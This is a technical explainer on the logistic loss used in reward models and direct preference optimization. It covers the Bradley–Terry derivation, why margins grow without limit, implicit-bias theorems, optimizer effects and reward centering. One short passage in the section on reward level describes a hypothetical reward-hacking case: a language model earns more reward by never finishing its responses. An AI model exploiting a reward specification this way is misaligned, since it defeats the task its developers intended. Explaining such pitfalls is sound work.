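# Logistic preference losses that never saturate, in reward models and direct preference optimization

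## How reward models and DPO learn from pairs of responses

Preference training is a late stage of language model development in which the model learns from comparisons. A person or another AI model sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use these comparisons in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a network that gives a response a single score, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's responses score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

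Both methods usually minimize the logistic loss. The model can always lower this loss by separating the better response further from the worse one, but the reduction shrinks as the separation grows.

Both methods remain in wide use. The most common objective for reward models still leads to this loss, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Ministral 3* (2026) reports using an online form of DPO, in which the model under training writes two new responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also reports an online stage, which for the larger of its two models follows a round of DPO on a fixed dataset. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO in final model quality, but that developers keep using DPO because it is simple and lets them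 try out data quickly.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a model π, a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on:

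log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

Log-probabilities that use natural logarithms are measured in nats. A token with probability one half contributes −0.69 nats, so a response of 200 such tokens has a log-probability of about −139. A rise of 3 nats multiplies a response's probability by e³, or about 20. Small changes in token probabilities can add up to a large change in the probability of a response. For example, a change of 10 nats spread evenly over 200 tokens is 0.05 nats per token, so each token becomes about 5% more or less likely.

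DPO uses the sum over the whole response, but some later variants do not. For example, simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses the average per token, as Lambert notes, and its numbers are not on the same scale as DPO's.

### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one labelled "chosen" (y_c) and one labelled "rejected" (y_r). For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, human labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). According to Lambert, most popular DPO datasets now take their labels from a strong AI model instead. For 125,000 of the pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen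 response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The developers did not compare individual responses in these pairs (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

Most datasets hold one label per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, say that each response is usually compared with only one other response, once. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four annotations per comparison and kept one at random to imitate typical data collection. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses two exceptions, MultiPref, with four annotations per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Developers may still merge these annotations before training. For example, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) averages the three most similar annotations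 and rounds the result to a single preference.

A single label doesn't show how much people disagree about a comparison. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats each label as one yes-or-no draw from an underlying probability. If 80% of people would prefer response A to response B, a dataset with one label for this pair contains "A" with probability 0.8 and "B" with probability 0.2, and the preference looks unanimous either way.

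### From the Bradley–Terry model to the reward-model loss

To get from labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce preferences. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and served early on to rank sports teams. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the model gives the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

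Dividing the top and bottom by exp r(x, y₁) gives a simpler form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the first response.

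Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Every response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between an annotator's two biases has a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is the model Thurstone proposed in 1927. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that real data may violate the Bradley–Terry formula.

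The loss follows by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probability of one recorded label is σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). For a whole dataset these probabilities multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximization into minimization, so that each pair contributes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

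The number m is the margin. The loss is 0.693 for a pair with m = 0, 0.313 for m = 1 and 0.0067 for m = 5.

In practice, a reward model is a language model with an added linear layer that outputs one number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an influential early application, added this layer to a model already fine-tuned on summaries. Today, the layer commonly takes as input the model's internal state at the last token of the response. Because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, adding 5 to both does not change the loss. Preference data therefore do not determine how good a response is in absolute terms, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a basic limit of such supervision. After training, the InstructGPT researchers set the zero point by shifting all scores so that responses written by their labellers had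 an average score of zero.

### From the KL-penalized objective to DPO

In RLHF the language model next learns to produce responses with high scores, but under a restraint. The training objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over prompts and over the model's own responses. The reference model π_ref is the fixed model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for this penalty: it discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model was a competent judge.

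This problem has an exact solution, which takes four steps to derive. Fix a prompt and write the objective as the average, over the model's responses, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving r/β inside the logarithm gives the average of log(π / [π_ref · exp(r/β)]). The expression in square brackets does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum,

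Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

makes it one. What remains to minimize is the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. Hence the best model is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimum is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 1. At the optimum, the response with the higher reward is 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. The optimum depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

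The obstacle to using this formula directly is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

A language model thus defines a reward of its own, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It cancels. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

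loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β · log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

The quantity β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that if the reference model gives every response some probability, every reward function has an equivalent of this form, which differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Azar and colleagues note that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model has reached the minimum of its own loss.

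Two symbols make the later arguments shorter. The log-ratio gap h is the amount, in nats, by which training has widened the difference in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response:

h = [log π(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x)] − [log π_ref(y_c|x) − log π_ref(y_r|x)].

The margin in DPO is then m = βh, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), as for a reward model. The DPO loss has no separate KL term. β is just the factor that converts nats into margin, so reaching a margin of m takes h = m/β nats. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and the online stage of *Apertus 1.5* also used 0.1. Azar and colleagues use h in the same sense but write τ for β.

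### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −115. The table shows this starting point and two possible results of training, A and B.

| | Reference model | Trained model A | Trained model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen response | −120 | −117 | −125 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −115 | −122 | −130 |
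| Chosen minus rejected | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| h | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| m at β = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

At the start of training the model equals its reference, so h is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693, whichever response is more likely. In model A the chosen response's log-probability rises by 3 nats and the rejected one's falls by 7, so h = 3 + 7 = 10. The chosen response has become about 20 times as likely, and the rejected one about 1,100 times less likely. In model B the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected one's falls by 15, so h = −5 + 15 = 10. The chosen response has become about 150 times less likely. The loss is exactly the same for both models because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. According to Lambert, both probabilities often fall in real DPO training, as they do in model B.

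The margin also depends on β. With β = 0.5, the same gap of 10 nats would give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.0067, and a gap of only 2 nats would give a margin of 1.

A growing margin can come with three effects that are easy to confuse. In a reward model, the scores can spread further apart while the order of the responses stays the same. In DPO, h can become so large that β hardly limits how far the trained model moves from the reference model. The chosen response can also become less likely while the loss falls, as in model B. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

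## Why the logistic loss has no finite best margin

Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving each parameter a small step against the slope of the loss. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m) = −1/(1 + e^m), so the gradient has size σ(−m). The slope is negative at every margin, so a gradient step on a single pair always raises that pair's margin.

| Margin m | Loss | Gradient size σ(−m) |
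|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

At large margins, the logistic loss and the size of its gradient are both close to e^(−m), so each further unit of margin divides them by about 2.7. Neither ever reaches zero, and the gradient never changes sign, so a single pair has no finite best margin. By contrast, the squared loss (m − 5)² has zero slope at m = 5 and a positive slope above it, so training would bring a margin of 7 back down.

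### How fast a single margin grows

The simplest case is one pair whose margin is itself the parameter. Gradient flow is an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where the time t stands for the sum of all step sizes so far. Under gradient flow the margin changes at the rate

dm/dt = 1/(1 + e^m).

Multiplying both sides by (1 + e^m) gives (1 + e^m) dm = dt. Integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

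m + e^m = t + 1.

The margin reaches 2 at t ≈ 8.4, 5 at t ≈ 152, 10 at t ≈ 22,000 and 15 at t ≈ 3.3 million. Once e^m is much larger than m, the equation reduces to m ≈ log t, so ten times as much training adds only log 10, or about 2.3, to the margin.

If the parameter is instead DPO's log-ratio gap h, the equation becomes m + e^m = β²t + 1. The factor is β² because the slope of the loss with respect to h is β times its slope with respect to m, and a change of one nat in h changes m by β. With β = 0.1, training takes 100 times as long to reach a given margin. Late in training, however, every tenfold increase in t adds 2.3/β nats to h, which is 23 nats for β = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for β = 0.5, so a smaller β eventually produces a larger gap.

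### Conflicting labels for the same pair

Growth stops at a finite value if labellers disagree about a pair and the dataset records the disagreement. Suppose a share p of the labels favours response A over response B, and let m be the margin in favour of A. The average loss is

p · log(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^m),

and its slope is σ(m) − p. The slope is negative while the model's predicted preference σ(m) is below p, and positive when it is above. The loss is lowest where σ(m) = p, or

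m = log(p/(1 − p)).

The best margin, log(p/(1 − p)), is 1.39 for p = 0.8, 2.20 for p = 0.9 and 4.60 for p = 0.99. It has no finite value at p = 1. In DPO with β = 0.1, the best log-ratio gap for p = 0.8 is 13.9 nats.

With a single label per pair, the recorded share is always 0 or 1. A few more labels can still be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, five independent labellers will all choose A about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, produces a finite best margin in the same way as real disagreement.

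### When a whole dataset has no finite solution

With many comparisons, a label on one pair can limit the margin of another. For the original Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has its own freely adjustable score, Ford proved in 1957 exactly when finite best scores exist. Butler and Whelan (2000) state the result in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, using sports teams as the items. Finite best scores exist if and only if there is no way to divide the teams into two groups so that the teams in one group won every game against the teams in the other.

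If such a division exists, adding the same constant to every score in the winning group leaves score differences within each group unchanged and makes every result between the groups more probable. A larger constant is always better, so no finite set of scores is best.

If labellers preferred response A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three responses can't be divided into winners and losers, and the scores that minimize the loss are equal. If the last label is instead A over C, A has won all its comparisons and its score can rise without limit. If the original cycle is kept and a response D is added whose only comparison is a loss to A, the best scores of A, B and C remain finite, but the score of D falls without limit. Butler and Whelan call this mixed case quasi-complete separation. In complete separation, which is what "separable data" means here, some set of scores ranks every compared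 pair as the labellers did.

Ford's condition can also be stated using a graph with an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), the condition holds exactly when one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that it is not enough for the items to be connected when the direction of the arrows is ignored.

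Rankings of chatbots easily meet Ford's condition. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in over 26,000 matches on average, so even a weak model wins sometimes. Preference datasets for reward models have only about N/2 comparisons for N responses. If each response had its own score, the condition would fail for every pair, because each chosen response has won its only comparison. Splitting one labeller's ranking into pairs doesn't satisfy the condition either, since pairs from a single ranking can't form a cycle.

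Reward models compute scores from features that many responses share, and this sharing can limit the margins. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. The margin of pair i is then w · z_i, where w is the vector of weights and z_i is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Training becomes ordinary logistic regression on these differences. The data are separable if some w makes every w · z_i positive. Doubling that w doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, and the doubling can be repeated without limit.

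With few features, separability is unlikely. For example, if response length were the only feature and labellers chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, no weight could rank every pair correctly, and the best weight would be finite. Separability is easy to achieve with many features. If the difference vectors z_i are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, some w gives every pair a positive margin whatever the labels are, including wrong ones. But if the same pair appears twice with opposite labels, its two difference vectors point in opposite directions, so no w can give both a positive margin.

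A neural reward model also learns its features, but its last layer is still linear. If the network ranks all its training pairs as labelled, scaling up the last layer lowers the loss further, so no finite setting of the weights is best. A language model trained with DPO has no single layer that scales all the margins. If it could set the probability of every response freely, the margin h would still have no upper limit, because the log-probability of a rejected response can decrease without limit.

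*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the logistic DPO loss can also keep increasing margins when labels are nearly separable. For example, if 100 pairs have the same feature difference and one of them has the opposite label, the best margin for the other 99 is finite, at log 99 or about 4.6, but a short training run may end before reaching it.

### Where gradient descent goes on separable data

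In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied what happens to the weights when the loss has no finite minimum. Their proof starts from the gradient, which is a sum over pairs of −σ(−m_i) · z_i. For any vector w* that ranks every pair correctly, the product of w* with the gradient is a sum of the negative terms −σ(−m_i) · (w* · z_i), so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero, which is possible here only if every margin grows without bound.

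The main theorem describes this growth. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The length of w therefore goes to infinity, while its direction settles. The limit is the maximum-margin separator, which is the direction whose smallest margin is as large as possible for weights of a given length.

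The logistic loss leads to this direction because gradient sizes fall exponentially with the margin. A pair with a margin of 5 has about 147 times the gradient of a pair with a margin of 10. Late in training, the weights therefore move almost entirely in response to the pairs with the smallest margins, called support vectors. The other pairs still gain margin because all pairs share the same weights. If ŵ gives an easy pair a margin of 3, that pair's margin grows like 3 log t, even though its own gradient has almost vanished.

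The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The model is linear in its weights.
- The training data are separable.
- The loss is smooth, always decreasing, and has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.
- Each step uses the whole dataset and the same, sufficiently small step size.
- Nothing penalizes large weights.

The direction of w approaches the same limit from any starting point, with a typical error of order 1/log t after t steps. The training loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Doubling the length of w requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

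Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that under mild conditions on the data, the weights diverge along the maximum-margin direction for any constant step size, even one so large that the loss oscillates. The results for nonlinear networks are weaker. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reviews proofs for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Once the loss of such a network is small enough, gradient flow takes it to zero, and the parameters approach a direction that satisfies necessary conditions for the maximum margin but may not achieve it. Networks with skip connections, which include transformers, are generally not homogeneous, and Vardi describes their behaviour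 as not well understood.

Soudry and colleagues also observed this growth in practice, in a convolutional network trained to classify images without regularization. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network still misclassified some images, and larger weights made it assign higher probability to the wrong classes. The same can happen with preference pairs. A held-out pair that the model ranks wrongly has a negative margin, and its logistic loss is roughly the size of that margin. The loss on held-out pairs can therefore rise while the ranking improves. Whether a language model writes better or worse text as margins grow is a separate question.

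### The early phase

A theorem about infinitely long training says little about a run of a few thousand steps. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives bounds that hold from the start. Let every vector z_i have length at most 1, let γ be the largest possible smallest margin for weights of length 1, and let L₀ be the initial loss. For the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, the loss under gradient flow satisfies

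1/(1/L₀ + t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1/(1/L₀ + γ²t).

With L₀ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the loss at t = 10,000 lies between 0.0001 and 0.01. The length of the weights is at least log(1/L₀ + γ²t), which is 4.6 here. Bao proves similar bounds for the logistic loss and for gradient descent with small steps. The length therefore begins to grow on the order of log t early, although a small γ delays this.

The direction of the weights also improves early on, but Bao's guarantee for it is much weaker. It ensures only that the cosine of the angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction reaches about γ in general, and about √γ for favourable datasets. For γ = 0.1 these values are 0.1 and 0.32, whereas perfect alignment would give 1. In Bao's simulations, the alignment rose quickly and levelled off while the length of the weights kept growing. A short training run can therefore produce large margins without coming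 close to the maximum-margin separator.

### Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so shrinking all the gradients uniformly has little effect on the size of the steps. This removes the main reason for the margin's slow growth.

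Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, use an idealized update in which a parameter with gradient g moves by the learning rate times g/(|g| + ε). The constant ε prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch. While |g| is much larger than ε, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, so the step size is nearly constant. For the single margin above, this gives m ≈ t instead of the m ≈ log t of gradient descent. The margin reaches 5 at t = 5 and 10 at t = 10, whereas under gradient descent it reaches them at t = 152 and t = 22,000. Once the gradient falls to about ε, at m ≈ 18.4 for ε = 10⁻⁸, the steps shrink with the gradient and the margin grows logarithmically, as it does under gradient descent.

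This calculation overstates the speed of real Adam in one respect. Adam estimates gradient size by averaging over many past steps, so when gradients fall quickly, the larger earlier values are still in the average and make the current step smaller.

Adam also changes the direction in which the weights grow. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, if ε is ignored, this direction tends to the one that maximizes the smallest margin for a given size of the largest single weight, rather than for a given Euclidean length. Fan and Szepesvári show that with a positive ε, the weights first approach this direction and only much later approach the Euclidean one that Soudry and colleagues found. Both results assume that each step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that when Adam uses one example per step, the limit can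 differ, and that for some specially constructed datasets the weights approach the Euclidean direction from the beginning.

### Learning-rate decay, weight decay and early stopping

Real training runs end, and three common practices keep margins finite even if the loss has no finite minimum.

Most training runs lower the learning rate over time. In the equation for the single margin, t is the sum of the learning rates, so a schedule with a finite sum leads to a finite margin. A rate that falls linearly from η to zero over T steps has a sum of ηT/2. The effect of a smaller sum depends on the optimizer. Cutting the sum from 10 to 5 lowers the margin from 2.18 to 1.50 under gradient descent, but from 10 to 5 under idealized Adam. Theorems about limits usually assume that the sum grows without bound, but the schedule still has a large effect. Fan and Szepesvári find that if the learning rate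 at step k falls like 1/√k, the number of steps before Adam's updates begin to shrink with the gradient grows like the square of log(1/ε). If the rate falls like 1/k, that number grows like a power of 1/ε, which is far larger.

Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. In its classical form it adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which gives the loss a finite minimum. If the margin m is the only parameter, the minimum is where σ(−m) = λm. The best margin is 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 7.2 for λ = 0.0001, so making the penalty 100 times weaker only about doubles the margin. Soudry and colleagues note that the solution with a fixed penalty is generally not the maximum-margin separator, although it approaches it as λ goes to zero.

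In fine-tuning, weight decay may have almost no effect. AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With a learning rate η of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, decay shrinks the weights by only 0.01% in total over 2,000 steps. It also pulls them towards zero rather than towards the reference model, so it does not specifically limit h.

The number of passes through the data is often the tightest limit on margin growth. *CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, uses one epoch by default and runs ordinary DPO for three epochs only to study how training evolves. In one epoch, the model takes one step on each pair, so most of the growth in a pair's margin must come from steps on other pairs that share features with it.

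### The maximum-margin theorem applied to DPO

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, carried the theorem of Soudry and colleagues over to DPO. A language model is not linear in its parameters, so they replaced the margin with its linear approximation around the starting point:

m_i ≈ Φ_i · Δθ, with Φ_i = β[∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)].

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters since the start of training, and both gradients are evaluated at the initial model. Because DPO starts at the reference model, every margin is zero at Δθ = 0. The problem is now logistic regression with Φ_i in place of z_i. If some Δθ gives every pair a positive margin, then under gradient flow the length of Δθ grows without limit and its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator.

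The proof assumes separable data, continuous gradient flow without weight decay, and a linear approximation that stays accurate however far the parameters move. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, since the theorem concerns parameters that move infinitely far. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout the training of large models.

Sasaki and Sato's theory predicts that a small share of the pairs determines the update. Under gradient flow, Δθ is a weighted sum of the vectors Φ_i, and each pair's weight is its gradient size σ(−m_i) added up over training. Pairs that the model separates early stop gaining weight. They measured the share of the total weight that belonged to the top 10% of 1,000 pairs, which would be 10% if all weights were equal.

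| Model | Dataset | Share of weight held by the top 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | HH-RLHF | 10.9% at epoch 1, 28.8% at epoch 100, 39.6% at epoch 1,000 |
| GPT-2 Medium | HH-RLHF | 11.0% at epoch 1, 32.3% at epoch 100, 43.7% at epoch 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 11.8% at epoch 1, 41.8% at epoch 2, 52.5% at epoch 3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 11.2% at epoch 1, 39.9% at epoch 2, 43.8% at epoch 3 |

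For GPT-2 trained on 100 pairs, the calculated upper bound on the number of support vectors in the linear approximation was 14 for the small model and 11 for the medium one.

The concentration is clear, but it is weak evidence for the theorem, because weight would also concentrate on a few pairs if the data were not separable. A pair that the model keeps ranking wrongly has a gradient size above 0.5 and would accumulate weight throughout training. The measurements show that many pairs lose most of their gradient, within three epochs for the two larger models, but not that the model has ranked every pair correctly or that its parameters are close to the maximum-margin direction.

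Sasaki and Sato mainly wanted to explain why DPO changes relatively few parameters. In all five models they tested, which had 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries of a typical Φ_i were near zero, compared with 4–20% for the corresponding vector in supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the near-zero entries in DPO to the cancelling gradients of tokens that the chosen and rejected responses share. In GPT-2, a measure of interference between two preference tasks was 11 to 35 times lower with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning.

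Their most direct evidence on margin growth comes from training GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The table gives average log-probabilities in nats.

| Epoch | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap in the table is the average h plus the reference model's own gap, which is constant, so changes in the gap equal changes in average h. Between epoch 1 and epoch 1,000, average h grew by 116.9 nats. Sasaki and Sato do not state the value of β. If it was 0.1, the average margin grew by 11.7.

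The gap's growth slowed from 0.43 nats per epoch before epoch 100 to 0.08 nats per epoch after it, but logarithmic growth would have slowed more. If the gap had grown in proportion to the logarithm of the epoch, it would have gained half as much between epochs 100 and 1,000 as between epochs 1 and 100, or about 21 nats, but it gained 74.6. The difference could be due to an optimizer such as Adam, a breakdown of the linear approximation, or a β so small that logarithmic growth had not yet begun at epoch 100. Sasaki and Sato do not name the optimizer or the learning rate, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

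The run differs greatly from ordinary DPO training, mainly because it trained on each of its 100 pairs 1,000 times, while a typical run uses each pair one to three times. Counting repeats, the model trained on 100,000 pairs, slightly fewer than in one pass through the 125,000 OLMo 3 pairs mentioned earlier. A set of 100 pairs is also much easier to separate than one of 100,000. The result shows that DPO can keep widening the gap for as long as training continues, but the 128.6 nats are not an estimate of what one epoch on a large dataset would produce. Sasaki and Sato do not report the log-probability gaps for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they trained for three epochs.

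## Drift in the level and scale of reward-model scores, and what centering corrects

A reward model's scores can drift in level or scale without changing the order of the responses. The reward level is the average score, and the reward scale is the spread around it. If a model scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, raising the level by 10 changes the scores to 11, 12 and 13, while multiplying the scale by 10 at the same level changes them to −8, 2 and 12.

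The logistic loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so it does not determine the level of those scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant C(x), which can be added to every score for a prompt x without changing the loss, can differ from prompt to prompt. A model could score every response to one prompt near 20 and every response to another near −20 without increasing its loss.

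If a pair's two scores were free parameters, each gradient step would raise one by as much as it lowered the other, and their average would stay the same. In a neural network the two scores share parameters, so their average can shift as the model learns the margins, and the loss does not correct that shift.

The loss does depend on the scale of the scores, but only conflicting labels keep that scale from growing, so the scores can end up in an odd range. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on the responses in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. The same researchers' regression reward models, which predict a human rating from 0 to 4, typically gave scores within that range.

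### What the level affects

An arbitrary level matters when a score has to be interpreted on its own. For example, a developer filtering training data might want to keep every response that scores above 3. This rule makes sense for a regression model, whose scores refer to a rating scale. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, developers using Bradley–Terry scores can only filter by comparing responses to the same prompt, such as by keeping the best of ten.

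Fixed rewards cause a similar problem. Suppose a developer gives every unfinished response a reward of 0 as a penalty. If complete responses score around −10, the language model gets a higher reward by never finishing.

The level also matters when a method passes a single score through the sigmoid. Scores of 11 and 8 become 0.99998 and 0.9997, which are nearly equal, although a difference of 3 is large in the Bradley–Terry model. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that sigmoid rewards often saturate near 0 or 1, and centers them on the mean of each preference pair.

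Eisenstein and colleagues needed to fix the level of the scores to combine several reward models into an ensemble. The table shows the scores that three hypothetical reward models give two responses to the same prompt.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | −9 | −10 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward model 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | −9 | −10 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.33 |

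Models 1 and 3 score A above B, but the median is higher for B because it always comes from model 2, whose level lies between the other two. The minimum always comes from model 1, so neither the median nor the minimum combines the three models' scores. Shifting each model's scores so that A and B average zero makes the median 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which matches the majority's ranking. The shift does not change which response has the higher mean, because it changes both means by the same amount.

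Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the level of its scores. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective doesn't depend on the level either, because adding C(x) to the rewards multiplies exp(r/β) for every response to the prompt, and the normalizer Z(x), by the same factor, which cancels.

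### Reward centering

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the level by adding a term to the reward-model loss for each pair:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + η · (r_c + r_r)²,

where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and η is a small positive weight. Their printed formula adds the term to an objective that they maximize, which would push the sum away from zero, so the sign there must be a slip.

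A pair with scores of 5 and −5 and a pair with scores of 11 and 1 both have a margin of 10. The first pair sums to zero and incurs no penalty. The second sums to 12, so with η = 0.01 its penalty is 0.01 × 12² = 1.44, while its logistic loss is only 0.000045. Training therefore strongly pushes both of its scores down by 6 and puts almost no pressure on their difference.

The same holds for any pair whose two scores the model can set freely. If m is the margin and s is the sum of the two scores, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) + ηs². The best sum is zero whatever the margin is, and the margin still has no finite best value because the first term keeps falling as m grows. Centering therefore fixes the level of the scores but does not limit the margin.

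Centering can also limit the scale of the scores when a response belongs to several pairs. Suppose a labeller ranks three responses and the model scores them d, 0 and −d. The pairs' score sums are d, 0 and −d, so the total penalty, 2ηd², grows with the spread. With η = 0.01, the total loss is lowest at d ≈ 2.9. This effect applies to datasets built from longer rankings, but in most preference datasets each response appears in only one pair.

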